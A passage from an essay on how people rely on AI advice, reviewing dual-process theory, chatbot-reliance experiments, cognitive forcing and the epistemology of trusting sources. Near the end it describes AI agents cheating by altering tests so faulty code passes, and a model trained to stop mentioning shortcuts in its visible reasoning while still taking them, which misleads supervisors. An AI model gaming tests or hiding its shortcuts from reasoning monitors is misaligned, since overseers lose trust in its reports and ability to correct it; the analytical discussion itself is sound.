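If *P* is 1, the 80% expert gets six times the weight of the 55% expert (0.30 against 0.05). If *P* is 1.9, which gave nearly the best choices in earlier simulations, the 80% expert gets about 30 times the weight.

Forst and Glöckner assigned each person to the model that best fitted their choices, decision times and confidence together. Choices alone would not have been enough, because every model matched more than 80% of them on average.

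| Best-fitting model | Told to decide intuitively | Told to deliberate | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network model | 63% | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted adding | 24% | 33% | 28% |
| Take-the-best | 9% | 11% | 10% |
| Tallying | 4% | 2% | 3% |

The two groups did not differ reliably (*p* = .288). If deliberation meant switching to step-by-step rules, the network model should also have fitted the deliberating group worse, but it fitted that group better, matching 95% of their choices compared with 91% for the intuitive group. People also took longer when the experts disagreed, even though the number of predictions never changed. Someone adding up the evidence one piece at a time should take about as long either way.

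So deliberation may have improved the same process instead of replacing it. The average value of *P* was 1.97 in the deliberating group and 1.70 in the other, which would mean that people who took their time gave the better experts more of the weight they deserved. But the difference wasn't significant once Forst and Glöckner corrected for the number of comparisons.

The study can't rule out a modest change in strategy. Forst and Glöckner planned a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized shift (0.30 on a standard measure, Cramér's *V*), and the observed difference was 0.20. Weighted adding rose from 24% to 33%, the direction a dual-process theorist would expect. A further check tested the models on choices they hadn't been fitted to. The network model's lead grew and there was again no sign of a shift, but this check used the same 128 people.

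The task may also have required little deliberation, since all the evidence was on the screen. And 5.6 seconds is long enough for some Type 2 thinking. Forst and Glöckner acknowledge that tasks requiring effortful, step-by-step work might involve a different kind of process, and that a model they didn't test might fit better. They don't conclude that intuition and deliberation are always the same.

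Their result is awkward for Gigerenzer too. Take-the-best fitted only one person in ten, though information was free and the task was not designed to favour that strategy. The network model also doesn't look much like the unimodel's picture of a person applying an if-then rule. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer define rules broadly enough to include associations, so they could count the network model as a rule. But the experiment would then support their claim that there is one kind of process more than their claim that the process consists of rules.

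### How much this matters for AI

A designer can ignore much of this dispute, because an interface that works will do so whichever side is right. Both sides expect tired or indifferent users to rely on whatever is easiest to use, and motivated users to look further. Both also think people respond to conflicts between answers. They disagree about whether deliberation uses a different kind of process.

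Exclusivity matters in practice. If only deliberation could produce right answers, making people think longer would be a promising remedy for most AI mistakes. If De Neys is right, it may matter more whether users have a competing answer in mind. A designer could provide one by showing the airline's entry requirements beside the chatbot's reply, so that a traveller would see any conflict without first suspecting one. This would only help if the second source were reliable and made different mistakes from the chatbot.

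The stock experiment also gives a rough idea of how much time deliberation can add. People in the deliberating group spent about 3.7 seconds more on each choice and got about four more right per 100, or roughly a minute and a half for each additional correct choice. That could be worth the time when deciding about a visa but not when choosing a restaurant. Those participants could also see how often each adviser had been right, an advantage few chatbot users have.

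## Does more deliberation lead to better use of AI advice?

Participants in the stock experiment had all the evidence on the screen, which chatbot users seldom do. If deliberation catches an AI's mistakes, as the simple dual-process account holds, people in a hurry should accept more wrong advice, and people who are prompted to think should accept less. Evans and Stanovich's own theory makes weaker predictions.

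Right advice matters too, since people who merely become more suspicious will end up like Ben, who rejected good answers along with bad ones.

### A 30-second limit

Shaw and Nave tested the first prediction in their second experiment. They gave 485 people the same kind of puzzles as before, and everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one randomly placed question. Of these people, 228 had 30 seconds per question and the other 257 had no time limit. Shaw and Nave expected the limit to increase reliance on the chatbot by suppressing deliberation.

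| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct on questions with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Consulted the chatbot when they could | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The limit clearly interfered with thinking, because accuracy without the chatbot fell by 14 points. But it didn't make people consult the chatbot more or accept more of its mistakes. Multiplying the consultation rate by the acceptance rate suggests that, when the chatbot was wrong, people followed it on roughly 40% of questions without the limit and 36% with it. Acceptance of right advice fell more than acceptance of wrong advice, but the difference was not reliable (*p* = .102).

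The prediction failed, but this was not a very good test of it. Consulting the chatbot takes time because people have to type the question, read the reply and then enter an answer. Forst and Glöckner's participants needed only 5.6 seconds for an intuitive choice, so 30 seconds is plenty for an intuition but not for much of a conversation. The limit therefore made it harder both to deliberate and to get advice. Shaw and Nave also counted unanswered questions as wrong. If they also counted them as rejections of the chatbot, some of those rejections came from people who would have accepted its answer but ran out of time. A better test would show the chatbot's answer from the start, so that accepting it is the quickest response.

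Shaw and Nave also emphasise that the chatbot, when right, offset the effect of the time limit for its regular users. Hurried people who consulted it at least twice answered 71.3% of questions correctly when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. If it had been right 19 times in 20, those rates would imply about 68% correct answers overall, roughly twice what hurried people managed alone. The comparison is loose because people chose how often to consult the chatbot. Still, a person with little time and a mostly reliable chatbot would probably do well to use it.

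### Money and feedback

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 people online and offered 238 of them 20 cents, plus entry into a $20 lottery, for each correct answer. These participants also learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the money nor the feedback.

| | Neither | Money and feedback |
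|---|---|---|
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Followed right advice, if they consulted it | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if they consulted it | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People became much better at telling right advice from wrong. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, up from 20.0%, and followed slightly more of the right advice. A dual-process theorist would expect this, since people with a reason to think should catch more mistakes.

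But Shaw and Nave gave the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell which one helped. Money makes people try harder. Feedback can teach them that the chatbot is unreliable, but also teach them about the puzzles. Someone who learns that "10 cents" was wrong may suspect a trap in the next question, whether or not she asks a chatbot about it.

A lower opinion of the chatbot can't be the whole explanation, because it would also have led people to reject more of its right answers. People also had little feedback to learn from, since each had the chatbot available for six questions, and someone who consulted it half the time got feedback on about three of its answers. However, they could have learned a narrower rule, such as "if the chatbot gives the obvious answer, it is probably wrong". The chatbot's wrong answers were always the tempting ones, so this rule would have improved people's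 choices without much extra thought about each puzzle.

Money and feedback raised accuracy on the question people answered without the chatbot by about 22 points, the same amount by which they raised rejection of wrong advice. Compared with working alone, wrong advice from the chatbot lowered accuracy by about 12 points when people had neither money nor feedback, and by about 19 points when they had both. Each person answered only one question alone, so the increase in harm may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the harm shrank. Money and feedback seem to have improved people's puzzle-solving more than their use of a chatbot.

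### Making people think before they accept

Doctors sometimes use checklists or a "diagnostic time-out", a pause before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this idea to AI advice, calling it cognitive forcing. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI gave good suggestions on three-quarters of the questions. On the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

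The study compared three forcing designs. One showed the AI's suggestion only if people clicked a button. Another had people answer before they could see the suggestion, then let them change their answer. The third made everyone wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. Some people worked without the AI. The analysis covers 199 people, each of whom tried two different designs.

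The table gives the results for finding the main source of carbohydrate when the AI was wrong.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

So forcing recovered a little under half of the right answers lost to the AI's bad advice. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably. For the whole decision, including the replacement, forcing raised correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% could easily be due to chance.

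Buçinca and colleagues also predicted that forcing would improve performance overall, but it didn't. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. Since they did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, they must have done somewhat worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%. On these rough figures, forcing makes no difference to overall accuracy when the AI is wrong about one time in five and lowers it when the AI is wrong less often, which fits Gigerenzer's view that the value of deliberation depends on the environment.

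*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that participants disliked the forcing designs. It quotes an expert who says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in high-stakes work may be more willing to tolerate them. The ratings in the experiment were milder. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust, liking and difficulty were not reliable. Buçinca and colleagues did find that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

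Forcing helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, but only on part of the task. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11%. The rise among other people, from 3% to 6%, was not reliable. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the main source of carbohydrate.

Buçinca and colleagues explain their results with dual-process theory. They think people rarely judge each suggestion and instead form a general idea of how competent the AI is, which they use to decide when to follow it. But this general idea is a source rule, and Kruglanski's unimodel leads to much the same description. All three designs also let people find their own answer before they saw the AI's, and on De Neys's account, people need a competing answer to notice that something is wrong.

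The photograph contained most of what people needed to find that answer, and about half of those without an AI found it. Pausing would probably help someone like Pollard less, because thinking alone could not answer Pollard's question.

### Later trials

Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) note in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that later attempts to reduce overreliance have had mixed results. They blame researchers for concentrating on behaviour and new tools without a theory of how people incorporate an AI's output into their own thinking.

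Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) adapted cognitive forcing to longer work. Their 214 participants did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to look for hidden assumptions in the plan, and some had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. Others did both exercises or neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load, but participants considered the what-if questions more helpful. Combining the exercises may have been useless or even harmful, although it presumably required the most thought.

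What people think about seems to matter, not only how much they think. If an AI plans a report for customers when it is meant for managers, someone who checks the plan for hidden assumptions has a good chance of noticing, while someone who imagines the steps in a different order may not.

Some chatbots push people towards a particular choice, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them at set points. An animated dog warned some of them whenever a second AI detected manipulation. The warnings cut the share of steered recommendations that people followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. In another group, the dog also required a written response. That group followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either figure.

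With only 30 people in each group, this result doesn't establish that writing a response weakened the warning, but there is no sign that writing helped. The warnings also didn't reliably make people better at reporting manipulation, and four in five participants never reported any. The warnings may have worked because they supplied evidence about the advice just when people had to decide. Kruglanski would expect a short, relevant cue like this to help even people who aren't thinking hard. However, Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only with steered recommendations, so the warnings might have put people off good advice too. Participants also didn't have to stay in the hotels they picked, so their choices had no real consequences.

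Cognitive forcing also failed in an experiment on psychiatric emergencies. In 2026, Shrika Vejandla and colleagues asked 373 people to make decisions about the risk of violence with recommendations from a biased AI. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, three forcing designs did not reduce the bias, and the failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) describes a more successful remedy for a similar problem. The researchers asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts whether to send medical help or the police to people in mental health crises. Participants showed no bias without the AI. Recommendations from a biased AI led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave a descriptive flag instead of a recommendation, participants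 went back to making unbiased decisions.

Perhaps the flags made people think more, because they still had to decide what to do. But the flags also prevented people from following a simple source rule, doing whatever the AI recommends, because the AI recommended nothing. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but it suggests that designers can change how people use advice without slowing them down.

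Forcing may even worsen automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. *Who Does What?*, a 2026 paper on the roles people assign to language models, notes that some researchers have found this effect, and it mentions alert fatigue among physicians. A doctor who has to dismiss dozens of prompts a day may soon dismiss them all without reading them, including important ones.

### Telling people to be sceptical

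An easier option is to tell people to be careful, as the standing notices on chatbots do. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested such an instruction with 131 people in four experiments, two in a laboratory and two online. Participants first sorted 216 images without help. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others sorted pictures as real or AI-generated. In a second session, they sorted the images again with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time, except during a middle stretch when its accuracy fell to 75%, then 60%, then 45%.

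Peters and Scharlau told all the participants that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. They also told one group to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. They expected this group to do better.

They measured performance with a statistic from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of real pictures a person calls real, and *F* is the share of fake pictures the person calls real. The function *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a *d′* of 0, and someone who calls 84% of the real pictures and 16% of the fake ones real has a *d′* of about 2. Advice raised the average *d′* from 0.95 to 1.83. For a person who favours neither answer, that is a rise from about 68% correct to 82%.

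| Change in *d′* with advice | Ordinary instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

People performed very slightly worse overall with the sceptical instruction. Peters and Scharlau describe this as no change with a small tendency to worsen, and the instruction helped in one of the four experiments. The instruction may have had no real effect, but the clearest difference was that people who received it gained less from right advice. Any protection it gave them against wrong advice was too small to distinguish from chance.

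This was a mild treatment, because people received the instruction only once, before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite an earlier experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen did reduce overreliance. They also told the sceptical group that human intuition is a useful guide to an AI's errors, so the instruction did more than ask people to deliberate.

Participants did notice when the advice got much worse. They reported less trust and more distrust, and these ratings did not return to their earlier levels when the advice improved. But their performance with the advice recovered, which is another case of people's reliance not matching their reported trust.

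### When checking is easier than doing

A person who suspects a mistake still needs a way to find it. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people decide whether to engage with an AI's explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people used a simulated AI to find the way out of mazes. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task.

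For example, if an AI has drawn a route through a large maze, checking that route is much quicker than finding one from scratch. Checking saves almost no time when the maze is tiny, so a person who wants to be sure may as well solve it alone.

This may be why explanations so often fail to help. In the meal experiment, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the main source of carbohydrate was missing from the list, so people could have caught the mistake by comparing the list with the photograph. But they would have had to examine the meal and judge which ingredient mattered, which is most of the task.

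In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested partial explanations, which reveal only part of the AI's solution. People have to work out the rest, which should make them think. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. If the amount of thinking were what protected people, partial solutions should have worked better than complete ones, which are easier to check.

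The theory that people weigh effort against benefit doesn't easily explain the puzzle results, though. Checking the answer "10 cents" takes a few seconds and hardly any skill, yet Shaw and Nave's participants followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers to questions like this. Perhaps they thought a mistake was too unlikely to justify even a quick check, or didn't realise how easy checking was. A dual-process theorist can explain the results more simply by saying that checking never occurred to them.

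### What each theory predicted

The simple dual-process account has a mixed record on predictions made in advance. Shaw and Nave correctly predicted that money and feedback would increase rejection of wrong advice, but they also expected a time limit to increase reliance on the chatbot, and it didn't. Buçinca and colleagues correctly predicted that forcing people to think would help when the AI was wrong, but it didn't help overall as they had expected. The account can accommodate these failures. Perhaps 30 seconds was too short to use a chatbot, and perhaps people who had to think talked themselves out of good advice. But accepting these explanations means accepting that more thinking doesn't reliably lead to better use of advice, which was the practical promise of the account.

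Kruglanski's unimodel fits nearly all of these findings, but it deserves less credit than it might seem to, because none of these researchers set out to test it and it could probably have explained the opposite results too. It best explains the effect of brief, timely warnings and the weak effect of a general instruction to be sceptical, which contains little evidence about any particular answer. It can also explain why forcing works when people know enough to produce their own answer.

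Ecological rationality explains less about why people accept advice, but it does explain why researchers shouldn't expect slowing people down to be always good or always bad. All the AIs in these experiments failed far more often than designers would tolerate in most products, so an intervention that makes people reject more advice will look better here than it would with an AI that rarely fails.

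Vasconcelos and colleagues made the most specific prediction, that explanations would help only when they made checking easy enough, and their results supported it. This prediction is easier to disprove than the claim that explanations or deliberation help in general. The result for partial explanations also fits. This is fairly good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but it doesn't show that people always weigh that effort sensibly.

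### Separating motivation, reliability and the cost of checking

A better experiment would vary the possible causes separately. It could use questions about entry requirements, with the chatbot's answer already on the screen so that nobody needs time to get it. The wrong answers should be ones that few people would give on their own. Researchers would randomly decide four things for each participant:

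- whether a correct answer earns a bonus
- whether the participant first sees how often the chatbot was right on similar questions
- whether the official entry rules are one click away or take several minutes to find
- whether the participant has to wait 30 seconds before answering.

Everyone would also answer a few questions without the chatbot, so that researchers could tell whether people had become better at using advice or just better at the task. With 100 people in each of its 16 groups, the experiment would need 1,600 participants, not many more than the 1,372 in Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined.

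If people mainly respond to what they know about the source, a poor record should lower their acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, unless it prompts them to check. If their decisions depend on how much effort checking takes, the one-click link should help them reject wrong answers and keep right ones, even without a bonus. The bonus should then matter most when the rules take several minutes to find, because people need a reason to spend that time.

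The wait would test the effect of deliberation itself. If the simple dual-process account is right, the wait should reduce acceptance of wrong answers even when the official rules are hard to find. If the wait helps only people who have the link to the rules, and the researchers can see in their logs that those people clicked on it, then deliberation helped by leading them to check.

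## Can rules for trusting a source be adaptive when the source is an AI?

A traveller who checks her chatbot's answer against the official entry requirements is still trusting whoever wrote them. People usually check one source by trusting another, so deliberation can't free them from the need for source rules, such as "if it's on the government's travel site, it is correct", but at best helps them choose better ones. A source rule is adaptive if people who follow it do better on the whole than they would with the available alternatives. Whether a rule for trusting an AI is adaptive depends on the AI and on what its users would do without it.

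### Why people have to trust sources

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists some of the many things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If a patient has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis, she has good reason to believe it, even if she could never follow the doctor's evidence.

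Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because someone who insisted on forming her own view of everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. He considers Kant's advice to think for oneself a romantic ideal. His argument is awkward for anyone who treats accepting an answer without scrutiny as a failure of thinking, since most patients accept most of what their doctors tell them without scrutinizing it.

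But he adds the condition that the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence, and asking one expert about another only makes the chain longer. If Pollard had asked a Chilean consular official, the chain would have been short. ChatGPT's answer may have come from an official page, an old forum post or no page in particular, and he couldn't have known which from a bare "no visa needed". A chatbot that links to its source gives users a way to follow the chain, provided they open the link and the page supports the answer.

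Some philosophers doubt that people can trust software at all. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, points out that scientists now depend on AI applications whose workings they can't inspect. A scientist who fakes a result can lose her job, but an AI application that invents one is not an agent anyone can hold to account. Theories about trust between colleagues therefore don't cover these applications.

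In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen thinks that people can trust objects as well as other people. An experienced climber trusts her rope in that she no longer wonders whether it will hold, which frees her attention for the climb. Likewise, trusting a source on a subject means being disposed not to question what it tells you about it, and not to reopen the matter for minor reasons. Nguyen considers this a sensible strategy because people have limited minds and can't keep re-examining everything they depend on.

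The strategy works well for ropes because a climber can learn a particular rope's history, which Nguyen notes matters more than the manufacturer's good intentions. A chatbot's history is harder to follow because the company can replace the underlying model and keep the name. A user who decided to trust ChatGPT a year ago may now be trusting a system she has never tested. Since minor evidence doesn't easily change settled trust, a few small mistakes may not make her reconsider.

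### Vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that humans have mental mechanisms for filtering what others tell them. Without these mechanisms, liars could exploit listeners so freely that listening would stop being worthwhile. Vigilance, on this view, is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide but also keep a low-level watch on where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody behaves oddly.

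The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people accept whatever they hear and only then reject some of it, which resembles the popular dual-process account. His participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each one was true or false. If they were distracted at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. Later experimenters did not find automatic acceptance when they used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father". Sperber and colleagues also ask how people could recognise when to be critical if they weren't already keeping watch. De Neys raises much the same problem about how people know when to deliberate.

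A reliable informant has to be competent and benevolent, and may be both only on some topics or in some circumstances. For example, you can trust someone who knows about Japanese prints to tell you about them, but less so when she is selling one. Such precise judgments take effort, so people often fall back on general impressions. In one experiment, people judged how trustworthy faces looked after seeing them for a tenth of a second, and their judgments correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit.

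Vigilance also gives speakers a reason to be honest. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends the view that this is largely why they tell the truth. A person knows that if her friends catch her misleading them, she will lose their trust. Users can abandon a chatbot, so its developer has a similar reason to make it accurate, but only to the extent that users notice its mistakes. If users mostly reward answers that sound good, the developer has a reason to improve how the answers sound.

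### How accurate does a chatbot have to be?

Shaw and Nave's first experiment is often read as a warning about trusting AI, but its results also allow a rough estimate of when access to a chatbot pays. Participants with access to one got 71.0% of the puzzles right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, and people without one got 45.8% right. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability *p* and people behave as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy in percent is then

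71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) = 31.5 + 39.5*p*

This exceeds 45.8 once *p* is above about 0.36. So even a chatbot that is wrong more often than right could raise average accuracy, because people consulted it on only about half the questions and sometimes rejected its mistakes. The table compares these habits with the cruder rule of always consulting the chatbot and accepting its answer.

| Chatbot is right | Accuracy with participants' habits | Accuracy if they always followed it |
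|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 41.4% | 25% |
| 50% of the time | 51.3% | 50% |
| 75% of the time | 61.1% | 75% |
| 95% of the time | 69.0% | 95% |

Someone who follows the crude rule of always accepting the chatbot's answer will get more puzzles right than someone with the participants' habits, once the chatbot is right more than about 52% of the time. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, someone who followed the rule without thinking about the puzzles would get 26 more out of 100 right than someone who consulted, ignored and second-guessed the chatbot as often as the participants did.

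These estimates assume that behaviour stays the same as *p* changes, which is doubtful. People would probably consult a very good chatbot more often and give up on a very bad one, at least if they could tell the difference. Shaw and Nave also assigned the chatbot's mistakes at random. Real chatbots may fail mainly on obscure questions, where users would have done badly anyway, or on local matters that users know well. And every mistake in the experiment had the same consequence, a lost mark on a puzzle.

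Still, the calculation is enough to refute the idea that accepting answers from an imperfect AI must be a mistake.

### What a source rule needs

People usually decide when to trust an AI, rather than trusting it about everything or never using it. They need cues to make that decision, so it isn't enough for the AI to be accurate on average. Five conditions make a rule based on a cue more likely to work.

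A rule for trusting a source is adaptive only if the cue it relies on predicts accuracy on the questions being asked. "If the chatbot does the conversion, it is correct" is a good rule for turning 12 miles into kilometres. The same confidence may be misplaced about a village museum's opening hours, because the museum's website could be out of date or not exist.

To learn when to trust an AI, users need feedback on whether it was right. A programmer who runs AI-written code often learns within seconds that it crashes. Someone who asks for a summary to avoid reading a long report may never learn what the summary left out. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosopher's study of how novices can choose between rival experts, uses the example of an eclipse. Ordinary people can't work out today whether the sun will be eclipsed over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see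 whether the forecast was right. If the same forecaster keeps being right, even a novice has good reason to trust her next forecast. Pollard got his feedback at an airport, too late to help with that trip, though he could use it for the next one.

When a rule relies on several sources agreeing, those sources should make different mistakes. Two chatbots that learned an outdated visa requirement from the same travel blog will agree and both be wrong.

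A cue for trusting a source becomes less reliable when someone improves the cue without improving the answers. A company that discovers customers trust answers with footnotes can have its chatbot add more footnotes, whether or not they support the answers. Money can also distort the content. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A user has a similar reason for caution when a chatbot recommends its owner's products.

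Finally, the mistakes shouldn't be concentrated where they do the most damage. Suppose one chatbot gets 5 travel questions in 100 wrong, all about restaurants, and each mistake costs $20. Another gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but that one is about a visa and costs $2,000. A user who knew only their overall accuracy would pick the second chatbot, even though its mistakes cost 20 times as much in total.

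### Fluency, speed and stated confidence

Fluency is an imperfect sign of knowledge even in people. Goldman allows that an expert who answers objections quickly and smoothly may have thought about them before, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who considers an expert's demeanour especially untrustworthy when there is a lucrative market for it, as there is for expert witnesses.

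Chatbots make a polished style very easy to produce. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) presented advice on eight financial decisions in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Some of the 285 American participants saw a correct label for the source, some saw a wrong one and some saw none. Style influenced people's judgments more broadly than the labels did, and the planner's style was the most popular even without a label.

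The recommendation was always the same, so the planner's style was no evidence of better advice. Participants lost nothing by preferring that style, but a chatbot can copy it while giving bad advice. The study is a limited guide to reliance because participants only rated how comfortable they would be following the advice. The researchers also adapted the planner's version by hand from the AI's, so participants may have liked it because it was better written.

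Speed is even harder to interpret. If a friend hesitates before telling you that you don't need a visa, you might reasonably look it up. A chatbot's delay may only mean that its servers are busy. It may also mean that the system is working through the question at length, which could be a bad sign because the question is hard, or a good sign because the answer has had more work.

Stated confidence can be an excellent cue if it varies with accuracy. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 15, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user could catch 8 of the 10 mistakes by checking those 15 answers. If the chatbot sounded certain every time, she would have to check 98 answers to be sure of catching as many. A developer who trains a chatbot on users' ratings may teach it to sound certain even when it is wrong, if users dislike hedging.

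### Agreement between models

Asking a second chatbot seems like an obvious precaution, but it can be as worthless as asking guides who repeat one another. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that their agreement adds nothing to his word. A second source's agreement is additional evidence only if that source is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. In symbols, if *A* means that the second source agrees,

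*P*(*A* | first is right) > *P*(*A* | first is wrong)

Suppose two chatbots each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. The value of their agreement depends on how many mistakes they share.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right | First chatbot's 20 mistakes revealed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 64 | 4 | 94% | 16 |
| Many shared mistakes | 72 | 12 | 86% | 8 |
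| All mistakes shared | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0 |

In the middle row, the second chatbot agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong, so its agreement is still some evidence that the answer is right. But a user who assumes that the chatbots' mistakes are independent will think an agreed answer has a 6% chance of being wrong, when the true figure is 14%. Developers train many chatbots on much of the same text, so their mistakes seem likely to overlap a fair amount. A better second opinion would come from a source that gets its facts independently, such as the airline's list of entry requirements.

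The philosopher Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. One possible exception is a follower who chose the guru after carefully comparing him with many others, since that choice is evidence of the guru's reliability. For instance, a hospital might test several AI models before building one into its software. The software would repeat that model's answers exactly, but the hospital's choice would still be a reason to trust them.

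### "Machines are objective"

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule that machines deserve more trust than people because they are more objective and accurate. The rule works well for pocket calculators, which give everyone the same answer and have hardly any way to be prejudiced, but it works poorly for systems that have learned from human writing and decisions. Anyone who applied it to the biased AI that led clinicians to send the police to African-American and Muslim men more often would have accepted the bias along with the recommendations.

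"Machine" is also a very broad category, and "AI" isn't much narrower. Suppose a company tries three AI agents on 100 tasks each and counts how often they cheat, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. The first agent cheats on 1 task. The other two, both from the same developer, cheat on 8 and 60 tasks.

Someone who judged all three by their average, 23%, would be far too suspicious of the first two and far too trusting of the third. Going by the developer's name wouldn't solve the problem either. If someone had good experiences with the agent that cheats on 8 tasks and concluded that anything from the same developer is fine, they could be wrong.

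The company couldn't tell from a low cheating rate which agent is most reliable about visas. The rate would also include only the cheating that someone detected. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses another AI to check records of the model's actions for cheating. That AI can miss cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

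### How a cue can stop working

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the people supervising them can read it for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it will skip a required test to save time, the supervisor knows to look more closely. Supervisors may also be tempted to relax when the reasoning mentions no shortcuts.

Training could make this rule much worse. Suppose a model takes shortcuts on 40 tasks in 100 and mentions 30 of them in its reasoning. Its developer starts penalising shortcuts, but notices only those that the reasoning mentions. After more training, the model still takes 40 shortcuts but mentions only 10. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would think the model had improved greatly. But among tasks where the reasoning mentions no shortcut, the share that involve one has risen from 14% (10 of 70) to 33% (30 of 90).

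Nobody in this example set out to deceive the supervisor. The penalty made the model less likely to mention a shortcut, so its silence became a less reliable sign that it had taken none. Any cue that a developer trains on directly, including expressions of doubt, could become less reliable in the same way.

More deliberation would not protect the supervisor here. She could carefully read every line of the reasoning and still be misled, because it would no longer contain the evidence. She would need another source, such as a record of what the model did.

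### When distrust helps

One response to unreliable cues is general wariness. Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2008), in *The value of distrust*, describe distrust as a mental signal that the environment isn't normal and that things may not be as they appear. Routine strategies work well in normal environments, but they make people easy to predict, so it makes sense to try something else when someone is trying to deceive them. In their research, people primed to feel trust did better at routine mathematical problems, while those primed to feel distrust did better at problems that needed an unconventional solution. Distrust seems to suit some tasks and not others, much as Gigerenzer would expect.

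Distrust may also change how people test their ideas. In Peter Wason's 1960 task, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule is only that the numbers increase. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" will typically try 8, 10, 12, which can't show that the guess is too narrow because it fits both the guess and the rule. Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz, in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, found that people with little general trust in others were more likely to try sets that didn't fit their guess.

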